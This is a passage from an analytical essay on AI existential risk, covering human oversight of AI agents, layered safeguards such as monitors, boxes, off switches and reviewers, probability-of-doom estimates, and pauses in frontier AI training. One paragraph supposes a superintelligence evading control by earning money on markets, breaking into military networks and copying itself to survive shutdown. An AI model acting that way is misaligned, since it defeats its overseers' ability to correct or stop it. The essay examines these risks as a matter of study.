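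A machine can also produce more than a person has time to read. Suppose an engineer who used to write her own code now directs AI agents that together produce 40 times as much. If she spent eight hours a day only reviewing, she would have twelve minutes to check what used to take her a whole day to write. Reading code is faster than writing it, but not usually 40 times faster, so either she skims or other AI systems do much of the checking.

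Something similar has already happened in research on human-machine teams. For *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents searched for papers, screened 15,495 of them, read the promising ones and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, and had an AI system from a different family of models audit a larger sample. They warn that models from different families may still make similar errors. The method is sensible, since the job would otherwise take people many months, but people checked only about one in 500 of the screened papers.

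People in such teams can still decide what the work is for and when to stop it. These decisions depend on what people want, which they may know better than the machine does even after it has surpassed them in skill. Kenny's reply holds up best if the person sets the goals and no longer checks the answers. But to set goals well, an engineer has to know what the system has been doing, and if she has no time to read its work, she will have to rely on the system's own account of it.

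## Whether weak replies add up to a strong one: the layered argument of the 2020s

An off switch works only if somebody uses it in time, a confined AI is useful only if it has some contact with the outside world, and human reviewers miss errors. But a defender of these replies doesn't need any one safeguard to be certain to work. If a catastrophe happens only when every safeguard fails, several mediocre safeguards may together be very good. This is the best general defence of the replies, because finding a fault in any one of them does not refute it.

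### The checkpoints

Swoboda and colleagues call one version of this defence the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, and reconstruct it roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints.
2. These include whether people build it, whether they give up control of the resources it needs, whether the economy becomes fully automated, whether they give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether they can still shut it down.
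3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

They conclude that people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions along the way. Most people who warn about AI would agree, since there would be little point in warning about something nobody could prevent. But a smoker who can quit may never do it. The argument justifies dismissing the risk only if people are also very likely to use at least one of their opportunities to prevent it.

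The checkpoint about resources comes from Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). Like Pinker, they point out that AI needs people to supply its electricity and chips. They add that a superintelligence would therefore want to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. It would lose this reason only in a fully automated economy, and people would have many chances to reconsider before they built one. This is a good argument against early extinction but a weaker one against losing control, because an AI could depend on people and keep them alive while still controlling them, as farmers do with cows.

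Swoboda and colleagues separate the decision to build a superintelligence from the checkpoints that come after it exists, which they think would offer little protection. A superintelligence, they argue, could make its own money on financial markets, break into military networks, and keep copies of itself in many places in case of a shutdown. Like Russell's answer about the off switch, this is true almost by definition, but it leaves out the weaker systems that come first. The economy could also be automated before a superintelligence exists, so that checkpoint may come earlier than they suppose.

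They find the decision to build more promising, but deciding not to build requires people to recognise that a system would be dangerous and to cooperate so that nobody builds it. Developers have often failed to predict what a new model could do. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, and none of them did.

### Four ways to survive

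Carlsmith's estimate started from what would have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), start from what would have to happen for humanity to survive. They describe four possibilities, which they call survival stories:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
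- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some extremely powerful systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Most of the dismissive replies fit somewhere on this list. "It cannot be built" falls under technical plateau, and "it will want nothing" falls under alignment. But the off switch, the box and the human-machine team all belong mainly to oversight, so anyone who counts them as three separate layers is partly counting one layer three times.

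Cappelen and colleagues see difficulties with every story. A technical plateau would protect people only if AI stopped improving before it became dangerous, and millions of systems no cleverer than people might be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the armed forces. Alignment might not last. If a company built AI systems that had no interest in people and flew off to explore space, it would then build a different kind, because it would want systems that were useful to it.

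Their main worry about oversight is that small risks accumulate. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, it would have about a 63% chance of failing within a thousand years. They deliberately consider a few thousand years, which makes their argument less relevant to the next few decades. The yearly risk might also fall as people gained experience.

To get a probability of doom, they estimate how likely each story is to fail if all the earlier ones have failed, and multiply the results. They give several examples:

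| Person estimating | Technical plateau succeeds | Cultural plateau succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | Probability of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

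"Doom" here means extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes a world where AI governs but people still run their private lives, though that would also be an existential catastrophe if people could never regain control. The same person should give a higher probability of doom if the definition includes that catastrophe.

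Moderate disagreements about each story produce enormous disagreements about doom. The strong optimist thinks each story is nine times as likely to succeed as the pessimist does, and ends up with a probability of doom 6,561 times lower. (The paper mistakenly applies that ratio to survival, which the optimist considers only about three times as likely.)

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful must still be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if it did, or her estimate of the risk will exceed 5%. This puts some of the burden of proof on optimists, who have to explain which story they are relying on.

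Even the moderate optimist's figure is a poor reason to stop worrying. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. With 8 billion people alive, a 6.25% chance of extinction means 500 million deaths on average, and even the strong optimist's one in 10,000 means 800,000.

### When safeguards fail together

Suppose people protect themselves from an AI system with a monitor, a sealed computer, an off switch and a human reviewer, each of which fails half the time. If the failures are independent, all four fail together 6.25% of the time (0.5⁴).

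But all four work worse against a system that is cleverer than the people in charge of it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the system outclasses its overseers, and that each safeguard then fails 90% of the time. For each safeguard still to fail half the time overall, it must fail about 23.3% of the time when the system doesn't outclass them, because 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.233 = 0.5. If the failures are otherwise independent, the chance that all four fail is

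0.4 × 0.9⁴ + 0.6 × 0.233⁴ ≈ 0.26.

The risk has risen from about 6% to about 26%, although each safeguard is as reliable as before. Someone who measured only how often each safeguard failed, and not whether they failed together, would miss the increase.

Adding more safeguards of the same kind hardly helps. A fifth would lower the risk only from 26% to 24%, because it too would usually fail against a system that outclasses people. A fifth that also failed half the time, but for reasons unrelated to the system's cleverness, would halve the risk to 13%. Well-chosen goals might be independent in this way, and so might a decision not to build the system.

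Cappelen and colleagues' formula can handle shared causes, because it uses the probability that each layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. In the example, the first safeguard fails half the time. Its failure is evidence that the system outclasses its overseers, so the second fails 71% of the time, the third 84% and the fourth 88%. Multiplying these gives 26% again. The moderate optimist uses 50% every time, which assumes that even three failures in a row don't make a fourth more likely. Cappelen and colleagues say that the difficulties facing their stories are structurally independent, but they also grant that conflict between AI and humanity would make both alignment and oversight harder.

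Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, points out another connection. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. If half the ways oversight could succeed depend on aligned AI, they disappear when alignment fails. Oversight then succeeds only 25% of the time, and the moderate optimist's risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Grossi also counts bans as a method of oversight, which raises the risk to 10.4%. The exact figures mean little, because they depend on how oversight is divided into equally likely parts. The correction doesn't apply to someone who had already assumed misaligned AI when she chose her 50% for oversight. But Grossi is right that the connection is easy to overlook.

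One layer can also weaken another by working well. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety device that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. They want people to be ready to push for a ban after an accident, though they don't suggest letting accidents happen. Grossi describes the reverse danger, in which an attempted ban cuts off research funding and then fails, leaving people to face a powerful system with outdated methods of controlling it.

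### Multiplying guesses

An estimate of this kind can be too high if it leaves out a way to survive. Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, suggests a world with many superhuman AI systems, none strong enough to defeat the rest. Humanity might survive there for much the same reason that no single person has destroyed it so far. A fifth story with a 50% chance of success would halve the moderate optimist's figure to about 3%. Grossi shows that four extra stories, each with a 50% chance, would reduce it to 0.39%.

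In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept Dung's scenario as a fifth possibility but doubt that they have missed much else, just as somebody who lists illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has covered most of the reasons why a friend might not turn up to a party. The comparison makes their list look more complete than it may be, because people have experience with parties but none with superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues also note that in Dung's scenario the misaligned systems might fight the aligned ones instead of bargaining with them, or might be able to destroy humanity whatever the aligned ones did.

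An estimate that starts from the ways humanity could be destroyed has the opposite weakness, because it is too low if it leaves one out. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes two routes to doom after an AI takeover, one through misaligned AI and one through AI that isn't corrigible. If every uncertain step has a 50% probability, the first route gives 12.5%, and adding the second raises the total to 18.75%. Dung therefore proposes treating estimates based on survival as upper bounds and those based on destruction as lower bounds.

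This is a sensible way to combine them, but it works only if the numbers for the individual steps are right. In the example with four safeguards, someone who forgot the shared cause would give an upper bound of 6% when the true risk was 26%. The estimates must also concern the same outcome and period, so Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 can't be a lower bound for a different kind of doom over thousands of years. Dividing doom into steps also doesn't create evidence about any of them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the usual comparisons, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, are no guide to the chance of losing control of a superintelligence.

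Even a correct average can mislead when the numbers behind it are extremely uncertain. This is the main point of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, in which Bates multiplied uncertain steps to get a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and argued that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. The four safeguards are an example. The chance that they all fail is 66% if the system outclasses its overseers and 0.3% if it doesn't, so the average of 26% describes neither case. The risk is most likely the tiny one, but somebody who can't tell which case she is in should still act on the 26%, and would gain a great deal by finding out.

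### Not building it

Deciding not to build a dangerous system is the safeguard that depends least on outwitting it. Steven Pinker, in his book *Enlightenment Now*, grants that one can imagine a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer", and answers, "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." Others dismiss the subject because they think nobody can control research.

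These replies conflict. If nobody can control research, somebody may build the machine whatever Pinker advises. If people can choose not to build it, then they can limit research, and it makes sense to discuss which limits are needed. Pinker's advice is also easier to follow when the makers know their machine is malevolent, but a company that builds a dangerous system will probably think it is building a useful one.

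The limits on human gene editing show that people can control some research. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. They supported continuing laboratory research. Three years later the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

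So the limits restrained most scientists but not all of them, and the authorities punished He only after the girls had been born. That record is tolerable when a violation affects a few children, terrible as it may be for them, but it would not be if a single violation could cause human extinction. Powerful AI might also bring someone a large fortune or a military advantage, which edited babies did not. However, training the largest AI models takes enormous numbers of scarce chips, which are much harder to hide than a few embryos. Cappelen and colleagues consider monitoring or restricting these chips a promising way to enforce a ban.

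They doubt that governments would agree to a ban on dangerous AI, because each country and company would gain by carrying on while the others stopped. Such a ban would have to hold everywhere, whereas a local ban can last a long time when nobody elsewhere undermines it. New Jersey, for instance, still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, and what drivers do in other states doesn't affect that ban.

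In 2024 Dario Amodei told an interviewer that companies accept sacrifices in an emergency, but that with AI there was only "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in". By September 2026 he wanted companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still rejected the option of not building AI, arguing that this would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments.

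On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that the company wanted better alignment and security for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

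*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A figure so far below six weeks is plausible, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and its rivals did not stop. But the estimate comes from a model of how AI progress speeds up, and nobody can yet check that model. It also counts only the time gained, so the delay could be worth more if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal.

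Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later models. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested these waits in the AI Futures Project's model, where a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The delay is longer than the wait, presumably because the wait recurs with every new model, but it is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year.

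The training delay is still evidence against the claim that nobody can control research. Anthropic, a leading company, held back its next model although no accident or law forced it to, which none of the laboratories had done when asked in 2023. But it controlled only its own research, and only for a few weeks. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that the world still lacks the tools to slow the whole field deliberately. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

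Critics of Anthropic want it to slow down much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver going 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down together. In July the AI Futures Project had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence altogether but can decide how soon it comes, a position somewhere between Pinker's and that of those who say nobody can control research.
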